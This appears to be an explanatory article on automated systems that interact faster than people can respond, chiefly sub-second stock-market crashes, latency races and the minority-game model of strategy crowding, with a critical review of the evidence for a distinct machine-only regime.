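# Ultrafast machine ecologies: automated systems that interact faster than people can respond

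## What does it mean for machines to interact faster than people can respond?

An ultrafast machine ecology is a population of automated systems that react to one another faster than people can respond. The best-documented example is the electronic stock market, where trading programs respond to one another's orders within millionths of a second. Similar questions arise for power-grid electronics, attack and defence software on computer networks, and groups of AI agents that exchange messages. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012). They found 18,520 extreme moves in stock prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds, and argued that machines alone set prices on such timescales.

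The word "ecology" comes from biology. In a machine ecology, many systems with different strategies compete for the same limited gains, and nobody directs the whole. The success of each system depends on what the others do. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, stress that one cannot work out the collective result from the behaviour of individual people or machines, even when the machines are very simple.

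Three times matter when comparing automated systems with people. Latency is the delay between a signal arriving and a system acting on it. Human response time is the time one attentive person needs to notice an event and act on it, from a few tenths of a second to about a second. Intervention time is the time people need to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it, often minutes. Much of the disagreement about machine speed arises because some writers mean response time and others mean intervention time.

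### How long people take

A human response has four stages: noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Psychologists estimate how long each stage takes by timing people on tasks that need more or fewer of the stages and subtracting one time from another.

The simplest reaction-time task is to press a button whenever a shape flashes up. Woods, Wyma and colleagues gave this task to 1,469 adults (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, 2015). The mean response time was 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and mouse. Noticing the flash took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest.

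Understanding and deciding take longer. In a companion experiment, reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice reaction time task*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,466 adults to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The mean response time rose to 550 milliseconds, of which 319 were spent telling the letters apart and choosing the button. People still got about 6.5% of the letters wrong. Choice time usually grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a relationship known as Hick's law. Practice weakens the effect, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites work in which well-trained people showed no such slowing.

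Johnson and colleagues give larger figures, writing that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react. These are reasonable round numbers for a cue that needs interpreting, but they are not biological limits. A trader with a finger on a prepared "sell" button could react to a flashing light in a quarter of a second. Reaction times also vary too much to give a sharp cutoff. In the letter task, the same person's responses typically varied by about 160 milliseconds from one trial to the next, and average times ranged from 472 milliseconds in the youngest group to 590 in the oldest.

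All these tasks make people seem faster than they usually are, because the volunteers were already watching the screen, expected a signal within a few seconds and knew how to respond in each version. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a harder position, since they may be watching a film when they are alerted to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The measurement ends when the driver first deliberately turns the wheel or presses the brake, well before anyone knows whether the manoeuvre worked.

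People take much longer to respond when they must first work out what has gone wrong. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 105 simulated emergencies handled by 12 control-room crews. Average diagnosis times ranged from 320 seconds for the simplest scenario to 625 seconds for the most complex, and crews reached the wrong diagnosis 11 times. The crews were working through written checklists, which deliberately slow them down, so a trader or network engineer might be quicker. But these times don't include any repair.

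### Machine times on the same scale

Trading systems work in microseconds (millionths of a second). *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) describes a US exchange that delayed traders by 350 microseconds by putting 38 miles of coiled fibre in front of its computers. Grid electronics and computer networks mostly operate in milliseconds. An inverter, which connects solar panels or batteries to the grid, adjusts its output within milliseconds, and a signal in glass fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. Language models are far slower. They generate text piece by piece, and a reply commonly takes seconds, or much longer if the model works through a problem first.

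| Event | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Usual winning margin in a London trading race, 2015 | 0.005–0.01 |
| Fastest reaction to a London exchange update, 2015 | 0.029 |
| Passage through 38 miles of coiled fibre | 0.35 |
| Inverter adjustment; network packet between cities | roughly 1 to tens |
| Person notices a flash | 131 |
| Person presses a button at a flash | 231 |
| Person chooses between two buttons | 550 |
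| Grandmaster recognises checkmate | 650 |
| Person notices a meaningful cue and acts | about 1,000 |
| Language model's reply | thousands |
| Driver takes back control, average | 2,720 |
| Control-room crew diagnoses an emergency, average | 320,000–625,000 |

A trading system responds several thousand times faster than a person can press a button. A language model doesn't have that large a speed advantage, but a group of models could exchange dozens of messages before a control-room crew finished diagnosing a problem.

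### The order book

Most of the evidence on machine ecologies comes from stock exchanges, so it helps to know how one works. An exchange keeps an order book for each share: a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will take, and if no one on the other side matches it, it waits in the book. A market order states only a quantity and trades at once at the best prices available. Suppose the book looks like this:

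| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 300 |
| Sell | $100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.98 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.97 | 500 |

A market order to sell 600 shares takes the 200 at $99.99, then the 300 at $99.98, then 100 of those at $99.97, so the price falls by two cents. If the buyers at $99.98 and $99.97 cancel just before the order arrives, and the next buy order is at $99.20, selling the same 600 shares lowers the price by 79 cents.

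Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. It consists largely of limit orders, which their owners can withdraw at any moment, and a program can do so in microseconds. Many of these programs belong to high-frequency trading (HFT) firms, whose automated trading depends on very low latency and holds positions only briefly.

### Why the race does not stop

Suppose bad news reaches the market and the share in the example is now worth only $99.95. The order to buy 200 shares at $99.99 is out of date, and whoever sells to it first gains four cents a share, or $8. Everyone has seen the same news, so the order's owner is trying to cancel it while others try to sell to it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the first message succeeds and the second fails, even if it arrives only a few microseconds later.

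This explains why firms that are already thousands of times faster than any person keep paying to become faster. Their rivals are other machines. If one firm trails another by five microseconds and cuts its latency by ten, it gets the whole $8 instead of its rival, and the rival then has the same reason to invest. That incentive doesn't depend on how fast the two firms already are.

For a long time, nobody could measure these races properly because ordinary market data record only orders that change the order book, which leaves out losing messages. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages including failed attempts. It counted a race when at least two participants sent messages to the exchange about the same share at the same price,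 some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume, or 44% if races are defined using a window of up to three milliseconds. Six firms won 82% of the races.

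An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated this figure from British data, and their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Traders who post limit orders bear the cost and pass it on by offering less favourable prices. Exchanges could remove the reward for arriving first by collecting orders for a brief interval and settling them together in an auction. They have little reason to do so, according to the economic model in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, because they profit from selling fast connections.

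Latencies have kept falling. Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance* puts the fastest observed reaction on the system of Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, at 2.8 microseconds, compared with 29 microseconds in the London data, although the two figures come from different exchanges and measuring points. Eurex's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* describes firms that begin sending a reply when the first bit of market data arrives and read the rest while the reply is being sent. If the data are uninteresting, the firm can change the reply's address so that it never reaches the trading system.

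### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of machine speed often fail to separate three claims: that machines act faster than people, that their interaction then becomes different in kind, and that people therefore lose control. Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the next. Johnson and colleagues make all three in a single argument, moving from the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds to an "all-machine phase" and then to a systemic threat.

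We can tell whether machines act faster than people can respond by timing both. Trading systems do, by any definition of human response. For language-model agents, the answer depends on whether responding means pressing a button or carrying out a full intervention.

Showing that fast interaction is different in kind requires comparing behaviour above and below the human timescale and finding more than a change in speed. If sub-second markets did exactly what slower markets do, only sooner, the two records would look alike once the time axis was stretched. Any difference could also have causes other than speed. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that machines also tend to be more predictable, more precise and less adaptable than people, and any of these traits could change how a market behaves once people drop out of it. The race for out-of-date orders also has a precedent in human trading.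 Aquilina and colleagues note that the rule of serving the earliest order first dates from trading floors, though computers apply it far more literally.

Response times alone cannot establish that people and institutions have lost control. Engineers have long automated tasks that people are too slow to do. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 nuclear standard that used time limits to determine which safety systems could rely on an operator and which had to start automatically. People still controlled those plants through decisions they had made at the design stage. People may also fail to control events that unfold more slowly than a human response. The stock market's Flash Crash of May 2010 took about five minutes, hundreds of times longer than a human response, but Jung's crews needed more than five minutes on average to diagnose even their simplest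 emergency.

People may still have some control over a system when no one approves each action or watches and can stop it. Johnson and colleagues note that financial markets have no real-time controller, so their safety depends on choosing good trading rules in advance. How well anyone can choose those rules depends on whether the interaction is predictable, which is why the statistics of sub-second price moves matter.

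## What did the first study of sub-second market crashes find?

Johnson and colleagues needed a large collection of price moves lasting less than a second to compare with slower ones. They got it from Nanex, a US market-data company that had studied such events after the Flash Crash of May 2010. Eric Hunsader of Nanex co-wrote the study. Nanex searched millisecond records of share prices from 3 January 2006 to 3 February 2011. *Brave new world*, Johnson and Zhao's review for the UK government's Foresight project on computer trading, uses the same events and lists the exchanges: the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq, several smaller American exchanges, and exchanges in London and Winnipeg.

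The 2012 preprint calls the events "black swans", a popular name for rare and unforeseen shocks. The version published in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 calls them ultrafast extreme events (UEEs) and adds an argument that they are too large to be due to chance. Both versions cover the same period and report the same number of events.

### What counts as an event

*Mini Flash Crashes* (Laly and Petitjean, 2019) credits the definition to Nanex. The price must tick at least ten times in one direction before ticking in the other, and move by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. A tick is a change in price from one trade to the next. A run that meets these conditions is a crash if the price falls and a spike if it rises. Even a tiny rise from one trade to the next ends a downward run.

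Cheap shares meet these conditions much more easily. American share prices normally move in whole cents, so ten ticks shift a price by at least ten cents. For a share below $12.50, that is more than 0.8%, so any unbroken run of ten ticks within 1.5 seconds counts. A $100 share has to move by more than 80 cents. The collection therefore mixes fairly modest runs in cheap shares with much more unusual moves in expensive ones.

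The preprint's example of a crash occurred on 4 November 2009 in the stock with ticker symbol ABK. The price fell 20 times in a row within 25 milliseconds, losing 22 cents (14%) in all, and then quickly recovered. Those figures imply a starting price of about $1.57 and an average step of about one cent, so the stock traded at nearly every price on the way down. In a spike on 1 October 2010, 31 upward ticks raised the price of another stock, SMCI, by $2.75 (26%), also in 25 milliseconds.

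Most events are far milder. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months, which averaged a price change of 2.45%, a duration of 413 milliseconds and about 19 trades. Prices also don't usually recover quickly. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in about a quarter of events in 2007 and 2008, the price had almost recovered after one trade, but in about 30% it had regained less than a fifth of the move even after dozens of trades.

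The ABK crash's reported duration of exactly 25 milliseconds may partly reflect the precision of the timestamps. Golub and colleagues, whose events seem to come from the same Nanex catalogue, say their timestamps are precise to 25 milliseconds, although Laly and Petitjean describe the data behind the 2013 paper as precise to the millisecond. If the timestamps were precise only to 25 milliseconds, the crash could have lasted up to about 50 milliseconds, which is still too short for a person to react.

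### How common the events were

The 18,520 events occurred over about 1,280 trading days, an average of about 14 a day across all the shares and exchanges. Laly (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, reaches a similar figure of about 15, while Johnson and Zhao give about ten and the preprint reports only "more than one" a day. The events were very unevenly spread. Golub and colleagues counted 2,919 in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, or about 127 per trading day and nearly a sixth of the total.

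Other researchers have found such events in separate data. Braun and colleagues counted 5,529 in 2007 and 2008 among the large companies in the S&P 500, with a two-second time limit because their timestamps were precise only to the second. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr applied the Nanex definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Raising their time limit from 1.5 to two seconds added less than 12% to the count, so the exact cutoff matters little.

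Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. Johnson and colleagues regard this decline as a sign of a separate machine regime, but the definition of an event would produce some of it anyway, because one tick in the opposite direction ends a run and a longer run allows more time for such a tick. If these ticks arrived at random about three times a second, the chance of a run lasting another 0.8 seconds would be e^(−3 × 0.8), or about 9%. That alone would make the longer events roughly ten times rarer, with no change in who is trading.

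Crashes and spikes were about equally frequent. In the months that Golub and colleagues studied, there were 2,380 crashes and 2,760 spikes. Johnson and colleagues infer that the events don't come from a rule that applies only to falling prices, such as the uptick rule, which restricts bets against a share while its price is dropping. That inference is sound, but the events could still come from a rule that works in both directions. Golub and colleagues blame one such rule, the exemption for intermarket sweep orders.

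Johnson and colleagues also doubt that news causes the events, because the events end so quickly and the price often bounces back. Speed is weak evidence, since trading programs can react to news within microseconds. Some events also seem to have had a common trigger. Braun and colleagues describe eight crashes within one second on 10 December 2008, all in the shares of six energy companies. They don't identify a cause, but it could have been news about oil.

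### Power laws

The claim of a separate regime depends mostly on the sizes of the events, and in particular on whether they follow a power law. A power law describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If the share of price moves larger than x is proportional to x^−μ, the sizes follow a power law with exponent μ. (Some authors give the exponent for the density of moves at each size, which is one higher.)

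With an exponent of 2, doubling the threshold always cuts the number of moves above it to a quarter, so moves above 2% are a quarter as common as moves above 1%, and moves above 20% are a quarter as common as moves above 10%. Very large moves are rare but still occur, whereas under a bell curve they almost never happen. A higher exponent makes large moves rarer.

Researchers had already found power laws in price changes over longer periods. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) gives a typical exponent of between 3 and 5 for price changes within and between days, which means that a move twice as large is 8 to 32 times rarer. If sub-second markets were just faster versions of slower ones, one might expect their price moves to follow a power law too.

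This also weakens the argument about chance in the 2013 paper. As Laly and Petitjean quote it, the events are typically more than 30 standard deviations larger than the average price movement around them, so chance would have produced essentially none. Events that large rule out a bell curve, which few people who study markets would have defended, but not a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, a move of 30 standard deviations is only a thousand times rarer than one of three, and five years of trading in many shares contain enough price changes for some moves of that size.

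One can fit a power law to any set of numbers, so a second measure is needed to show whether the fit is any good. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) sets out a standard procedure:

1. Find the exponent that best fits the data, and the smallest size above which the law seems to hold.
2. Measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted law.
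3. Generate many artificial samples that follow the fitted law exactly, and measure the same gap for each.
4. Count the share of artificial samples whose gap is larger than the real one. This share is the goodness-of-fit p value.

A p value near 0 means that the data lie further from the law than random variation would explain, while a value near 1 means that they lie closer to it than most samples that do follow it. Unlike in most statistical tests, a high p value therefore favours the hypothesis that the data follow the law. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because other distributions may also fit, especially in a small sample.

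### The change below one second

Johnson and colleagues set a minimum duration, kept every event that lasted at least that long, and calculated the exponent and p value for the sizes. They then lowered the minimum step by step and repeated the calculation, treating crashes and spikes separately.

The power law fitted very well when the minimum duration was above one second, with Johnson and Zhao reporting p values of 0.974 for crashes and 0.912 for spikes. As they included shorter events, the fit broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They found no evidence of a power law among events shorter than one second.

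Johnson and colleagues interpret these numbers as the point at which people become too slow to influence prices. The figure for crashes matches the time they say a chess grandmaster needs to recognise checkmate. Most investors own shares and lose money when prices fall, so they would react to a crash as quickly as they physically can. They have no need to hurry when prices jump, which would explain why the figure for spikes is larger. Johnson and colleagues also compare the market to a group of animals, which detects danger sooner than a single animal would.

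This explanation was fitted to the numbers after they were known. Traders who have bet on a falling price have just as much reason to hurry when the price jumps. A 950-millisecond threshold for crashes would have been just as easy to explain, since people might freeze when they are losing money, for example. Human response times range from about a quarter of a second to a second or more, depending on the task, so almost any threshold would have matched one of them.

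There is also less reason to expect this match than there seems to be. The grandmaster's time doesn't include making a move, and a trader can affect a crash only by acting before it ends. In a crash that lasts 700 milliseconds, a trader who needed 650 to recognise it would have 50 left to place an order, even if the first tick had been enough to reveal it. If people's reactions shape the longer events, their influence should fade out at durations well above their response time.

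### How strong is the evidence for a break?

The samples in the main test overlap, because the sample of events longer than half a second includes every event longer than one second. They also differ greatly in size. Johnson and Zhao's chart shows roughly 2,000 events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds. The count falls to about 200 for events lasting 900 to 1,000 milliseconds, and is lower in each later band. That suggests something like a thousand of the 18,520 events lasted more than one second.

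Larger samples reveal smaller departures from a power law. Random variation makes a sample differ from the true distribution by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of events, so the difference is about 5 percentage points with 400 events and about 1 with 10,000. If the true distribution of sizes differed from a power law by 2 percentage points at every duration, a test on 400 long events would probably miss it, but a test on 10,000 events would detect it. Lowering the minimum duration would therefore make the p value fall sharply because it added events, even though nothing about the market had changed.

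For the same reason, the figures of 650 and 950 milliseconds don't mark exactly where behaviour changes. If shorter events are different, the fit will fail only once the sample includes enough of them to have a noticeable effect. The real boundary would then be at a longer duration than the figure given, and the difference between the figures for crashes and spikes could partly reflect how many of each there were.

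Clustering adds to the problem, because the standard test treats events as independent. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach, 2019) shows that such tests wrongly reject statistical laws when the observations are correlated. One remedy is to thin the data until the remaining observations are roughly independent. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) reports that tests that reject a law on the full sample often fail to reject it on the thinned one. Ultrafast events are correlated. Henrichs and colleagues found 492 of their events on one day, 28 January 2021. Of those, 444 were in the shares of American Airlines, and they contain much less information than 444 independent events would.

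Johnson and Zhao also made a better comparison that avoids the overlap. They sorted the events into 15 duration bands, such as 400 to 500 milliseconds and 500 to 600, and tested whether the sizes in each pair of bands could have come from the same distribution. The sizes in bands above one second had little in common with those in bands a few hundred milliseconds below one second. Small samples can't easily explain this, because they make it harder to detect a difference between two bands. This is the best evidence in either document that short and long events differ in more than their duration.

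It is less clear that the change is abrupt. Johnson and Zhao examined several properties of the events, and the change appears in a different place for each:

| Property | Approximate duration at which it changes |
|---|---|
| Fit of crash sizes to a power law | 650 ms |
| Fit of spike sizes to a power law | 950 ms |
| Similarity of sizes between separate bands | 800–900 ms |
| Variation in the number of trades per event | just under 1,000 ms |
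| Distribution of the durations themselves | 1,000 ms |

The last of these may be an artefact of the search, which excluded everything longer than 1.5 seconds. Any curve of the durations has to bend downwards near that limit. Johnson and Zhao also write that the distribution of sizes shows "a gradual shifting" from one duration range to the next, which fits poorly with their claim of a sudden transition.

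The definition of an event could also create a difference between short and long events. A share that qualifies in 50 milliseconds must tick ten times almost at once, as when a large order works its way down the order book. Over 1.4 seconds the ticks can come slowly, but only if nobody trades in the opposite direction, which is more likely in a share that few people are trading. The two groups may therefore contain different kinds of share in different conditions. Johnson and Zhao mention a simpler explanation, that longer events are larger on average because they have more time to grow.

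A definition that ignores small reversals might give different results. Filimonov and Sornette used one to study rising and falling runs in stock-index futures (contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date) from 2005 to 2011, with prices at 30-second intervals. In their example, a strict definition would split a 40% fall into two falls of about 20% because the price rose by 0.01% in the middle. The sizes of their runs mostly followed a power law, but the very largest, including the Flash Crash of May 2010, were too big to fit it. People had time to take part in those runs, so a departure from a power law is not by itself a sign that machines are acting alone.

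None of the later recounts resolves the question. Braun and colleagues had timestamps precise only to the second, so they could not sort events by fractions of a second. Henrichs and colleagues had much finer timestamps but used them to study liquidity and recovery, and did not repeat the test by duration.

### Who was trading?

The largest gap in the evidence is that the price records don't show who placed the orders. Braun and colleagues point out that American markets had no equivalent of the marker that the German exchange Xetra used for automated trades. Without one, researchers can't check whether people took part in the events longer than one second, which programs alone could also have produced. The records don't rule out human involvement in the shorter events either, because a person can start a 25-millisecond crash by pressing a button to sell a large block of shares, even though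 no one can respond to the crash while it is happening.

Johnson and colleagues accept that choosing between explanations may require data on the identity of trades. Without such data, their argument that the absence of people causes the change relies on a theoretical model. In the model, fast programs choose from only a few simple strategies, and many end up using the same one at once.

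## Why might a machine-only market behave differently in kind?

Johnson and colleagues attribute the change in market behavior below one second to a shortage of strategies, which makes fast programs buy or sell together. Human traders use enough different strategies that this does not happen often. Their argument is based on a mathematical model that physicists had already studied for other purposes.

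### A game that only the minority can win

The model comes from a puzzle that Moro describes in *The Minority Game*. Each week, people decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, and they enjoy the evening only if the bar isn't too full. No forecast can be right for everyone, because if everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes and fills it. Physicists turned the puzzle into the minority game, in which an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as buying and selling, and those who choose the less popular option win.

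Johnson and colleagues use a version in which agents can also sit out. They leave most of the rules to earlier work, including that of Jefferies, Lamper and Johnson, in *Anatomy of extreme events in a complex adaptive system*. At the start, each agent draws two or more strategies at random. A strategy is a table that gives an instruction, "buy" or "sell", for every possible recent history. Each round then has four steps:

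1. All N agents see the last m price moves as a string of bits, with 0 for a fall and 1 for a rise. If m is 3, two falls followed by a rise appear as 001.
2. Each agent follows whichever of its strategies has the most points from recent rounds, or sits out if none has enough.
3. The price rises if more agents buy than sell, and falls if more sell than buy.
4. Every strategy whose instruction matched the minority side gains a point, and every other strategy loses one, whether or not anyone used it.

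The game's rule of rewarding the minority makes sense for a trader who buys at a low price while most others are selling. It fits a crash less well, because someone who sells at the start of a crash profits when others follow. Moro accepts that some of the game's assumptions may be questionable for financial markets and treats the link between the game and markets as conceptual.

### How crowds form

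With m = 2 there are four possible histories, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible strategies. Many of these nearly duplicate one another. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, pick out a smaller set of 2^(m+1) strategies, eight in this case. Any two strategies in the set either always give opposite instructions or agree exactly half the time. The game behaves almost identically when agents draw only from this set, so its size is a fair measure of how many really different strategies exist. Dividing it by the number of agents gives the quantity on which the whole theory turns:

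η = 2^(m+1) / N

When η is well above 1, agents rarely share a strategy, and their choices resemble independent coin flips. If 101 people each flip a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the number of buyers minus the number of sellers has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10. Because most of the choices cancel out, the swings grow only as √N, so four times as many agents produce swings twice as large.

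When η is well below 1, the agents have to share a few strategies, so many of them use the same strategy at the same moment without having agreed to. This is called strategy crowding. New agents make the existing groups larger instead of forming new ones, so the swings grow in proportion to the number of agents, N.

Johnson and colleagues give formulas for σ, the standard deviation of the model's price moves, with each move measured as the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. They assume that nearly all N agents trade in every round, and for η below 1 they also assume that each agent holds two strategies.

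| Regime | σ |
|---|---|
| η < 1, lower value | N × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) ÷ √(3 × 2^(m+1)) |
| η < 1, upper value | √2 × the lower value |
| η > 1 | √N × √(1 − N ÷ 2^(m+1)) |

In a small example of Hart and Johnson's derivation, 101 agents have two strategies each and m = 2, so η is 8/101, or about 0.08. An agent uses the top-scoring strategy if at least one of its two draws was that strategy, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)², or 15/64. About 24 agents therefore form a crowd. The opposite strategy always has the lowest score, so an agent uses it only if both draws were that strategy, which has a probability of 1/64. One or two agents are in this "anticrowd", and their trades cancel those of one or two agents in the crowd. The other 22 or so agents in the crowd always move together.

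The other three pairs of opposite strategies leave net crowds of about 16, 9 and 3. The four pairs act independently, so the squares of their net crowds add, and the upper value is the square root of 22² + 16² + 9² + 3², or about 29. The lower value, about 20, comes from assuming that the opposite of a popular strategy is as likely to be popular as any other, so that crowds and anticrowds cancel more fully. The preprint treats the two values as bounds on σ, but Hart and Johnson warn that they are limiting cases rather than strict bounds.

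With m = 9, the same 101 agents have 1,024 distinct strategies to draw on. Then η is about 10, and σ is about 9.5, slightly less than for coin flips. The formulas also give values for the cases in between:

| m | η | σ for 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 20–29 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 15–21 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 10–15 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 7–10 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Coin flips | – | 10 |

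The swings are smallest when η is near 1, where crowds and anticrowds are about equal in size, and they grow gradually as η falls. Hart and Johnson's simulations have their minimum in the same place, at an m of about 5 or 6. The agents produce larger swings than coin flips would only once η is below a threshold somewhere between a third and two-thirds. Crowding can therefore explain violent price moves only if η is well below 1.

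### How a crash starts without news

A crash requires many moves in the same direction, not just large swings. Jefferies and colleagues traced such runs to a property of the all-down history. With m = 3, a fall after 000 leads back to 000, so every agent consults the same line of its table again. By contrast, a fall after 011 leads to 110, for which the strategies may give quite different instructions.

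Suppose the price has often risen after three falls in a row. Sellers were in the minority each time, so every strategy that sells after three falls gained a point. Suppose these strategies now have a net gain of 20 points. The next time the price falls three times in a row, many agents sell. The price falls again, so the history is still 000 and the same agents sell again. But sellers are now in the majority, so their strategies lose a point at every step. After about 20 steps the gain is gone and the crash ends.

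Johnson and colleagues call this accumulated gain the weight of the history. A rebound works the same way. If the price then rises three times, the history becomes 111, and another rise leaves it at 111. If a similar weight has built up behind buying after three rises, the agents buy repeatedly and the price climbs back; otherwise it stays down. Neither the crash nor the rebound requires outside news. *Minority Games*, a 2008 review, describes how crash-like swings can also occur in some versions of the game when many speculators suddenly start trading at once.

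A crash should last as many steps as the weight of the all-down history, so in principle one could predict its length before it began. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a step might last about 2 milliseconds, the shortest time in which market information updates. A weight of 20 would then produce a crash of 40 milliseconds, which roughly matches the ABK crash and its 20 consecutive falls. The 2-millisecond step fits less well with the average event that Golub and colleagues examined, which lasted 413 milliseconds but contained only about 19 trades. That event would span more than 200 steps, nearly all of them without a trade.

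It is also unclear whether crashes of this kind belong to the crowded regime. Jefferies and colleagues studied them where the number of strategies in play is comparable to the number available, which suggests an η near 1. In the basic game, where nobody can sit out, heavy crowding seems to make long runs less likely. Challet and Marsili found in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that when a history recurs in the crowded regime, agents tend to do the opposite of what they did the time before. A fall after 000 would then usually be followed by a rise the next time 000 occurred. Letting agents sit out changes the dynamics, and the preprint includes simulated prices with frequent sharp drops for η below 1. But these are sample price paths, and the preprint does not count crashes at different values of η.

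If crowding is the cause, the remedy is more variety. Johnson and colleagues calculate that adding agents with random strategies would shrink the swings by a factor of up to √2, from 29 to 20 in the example. Adding agents that do the opposite of the most popular strategies should shrink crashes about tenfold, but someone would first have to find out which strategies are popular. Jefferies and colleagues propose estimating the weights from past prices and stepping in when one grows large, which only another program could do on a timescale of milliseconds.

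### What the model predicts

For η below 1, Johnson and colleagues expect frequent, abrupt, brief price moves. Agents act in groups, so some sizes of price move don't occur, and the sizes shouldn't follow a power law. For η above 1, they expect large moves to be rarer and slower and to follow a power law. These predictions match the pattern they report in the data at timescales above and below one second.

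The agreement is only qualitative because the model doesn't represent time in seconds, so neither 650 milliseconds nor one second has any special significance in it. If every agent kept its strategies but acted a thousand times faster, the model would produce the same sequence of prices in a thousandth of the time. Speed can matter in the model only if it changes the number of agents or the number of price moves they take into account.

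A closely related model also gives a different prediction about power laws. In *Criticality and finite size effects in a simple realistic model of stock market*, Challet and Marsili solved a version with "producers", who always trade, and "speculators", who trade only when their strategy does well enough. With few speculators, price moves follow a bell curve. As more join, a power law appears, and with 20 speculators per possible history its exponent is about 2.8, close to the value of about 3 they cite for real markets. If strategies are counted as Johnson and colleagues count them, η is then about 0.1, deep in the crowded regime, where Johnson and colleagues' theory predicts no power law. The comparison is rough, because each speculator has only one strategy and the histories are random, but it does show that crowding needn't destroy a power law.

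The same model casts doubt on the claim that swings grow in proportion to N. If speculators trade only when they expect a profit, adding more of them eventually has no effect on the swings, because nearly all the newcomers sit out. If they are willing to trade at a small loss, the swings keep growing. Johnson and colleagues' model lets traders sit out, but their formulas avoid this problem by assuming that almost everyone trades. Hart and Johnson regard the option to sit out as a crucial feature of real markets.

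### Must fast programs be simple?

Only one step in the argument connects speed to crowding. Johnson and colleagues reason that a program that has to run extremely quickly must be fairly simple and can't use much past information. They conclude that m is small, so 2^(m+1) is less than N and η is below 1. In the mixed phase, they expect people to widen the range of strategies, because people have free will and can override a program in many ways. Longer periods also contain more price moves to consider, which would make m larger. This is plausible, but they didn't measure m, N or η in any market.

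Programs probably do use little information at the very fastest speeds. The Eurex firms that begin sending a reply when the first bit of market data arrives can't base the start of that reply on the rest of the message. But those races are decided by a few microseconds, while a price crash that lasts half a second goes on for 500,000. A program could do a great deal of calculation in that time and still act long before any person. The pressure to be simple is strongest at speeds thousands of times faster than the supposed boundary between the mixed phase and the all-machine phase.

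In the model, a strategy can be complex enough to avoid crowding and still run at high speed. With 101 agents, m = 9 is enough to bring η to about 10. Each strategy is then a table of 512 yes-or-no entries, which takes up 64 bytes of memory, and an ordinary processor can look up an entry in a table that small in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Firms can also spend months designing a strategy that takes almost no time to run. A short reaction time therefore limits how much new information the program can use before it acts, but not how much thought or data goes into the strategy beforehand.

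Real trading strategies differ in ways the model leaves out. Two programs that use only the latest price change may still trade different amounts, follow different shares or hold their positions for different lengths of time. But firms that buy the same data, hire from the same pool of people and seek the same profits may end up with similar programs, however much memory those programs have. The number of possible strategies is therefore a poor guide to how many are in use.

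Removing people from a market reduces the number of agents, N, as well as the number of strategies, and a smaller N makes η larger. Six firms won most of the London races that Aquilina and colleagues counted. If only ten agents are fast enough to take part, then even with m = 2 there are eight strategies, and η is 0.8. At that value the formulas predict smaller swings than coin flips would produce. There may be many more agents than firms, since one firm can run many programs and slower algorithms also trade. But without a count of the agents, we can't assume that the all-machine phase is the crowded one.

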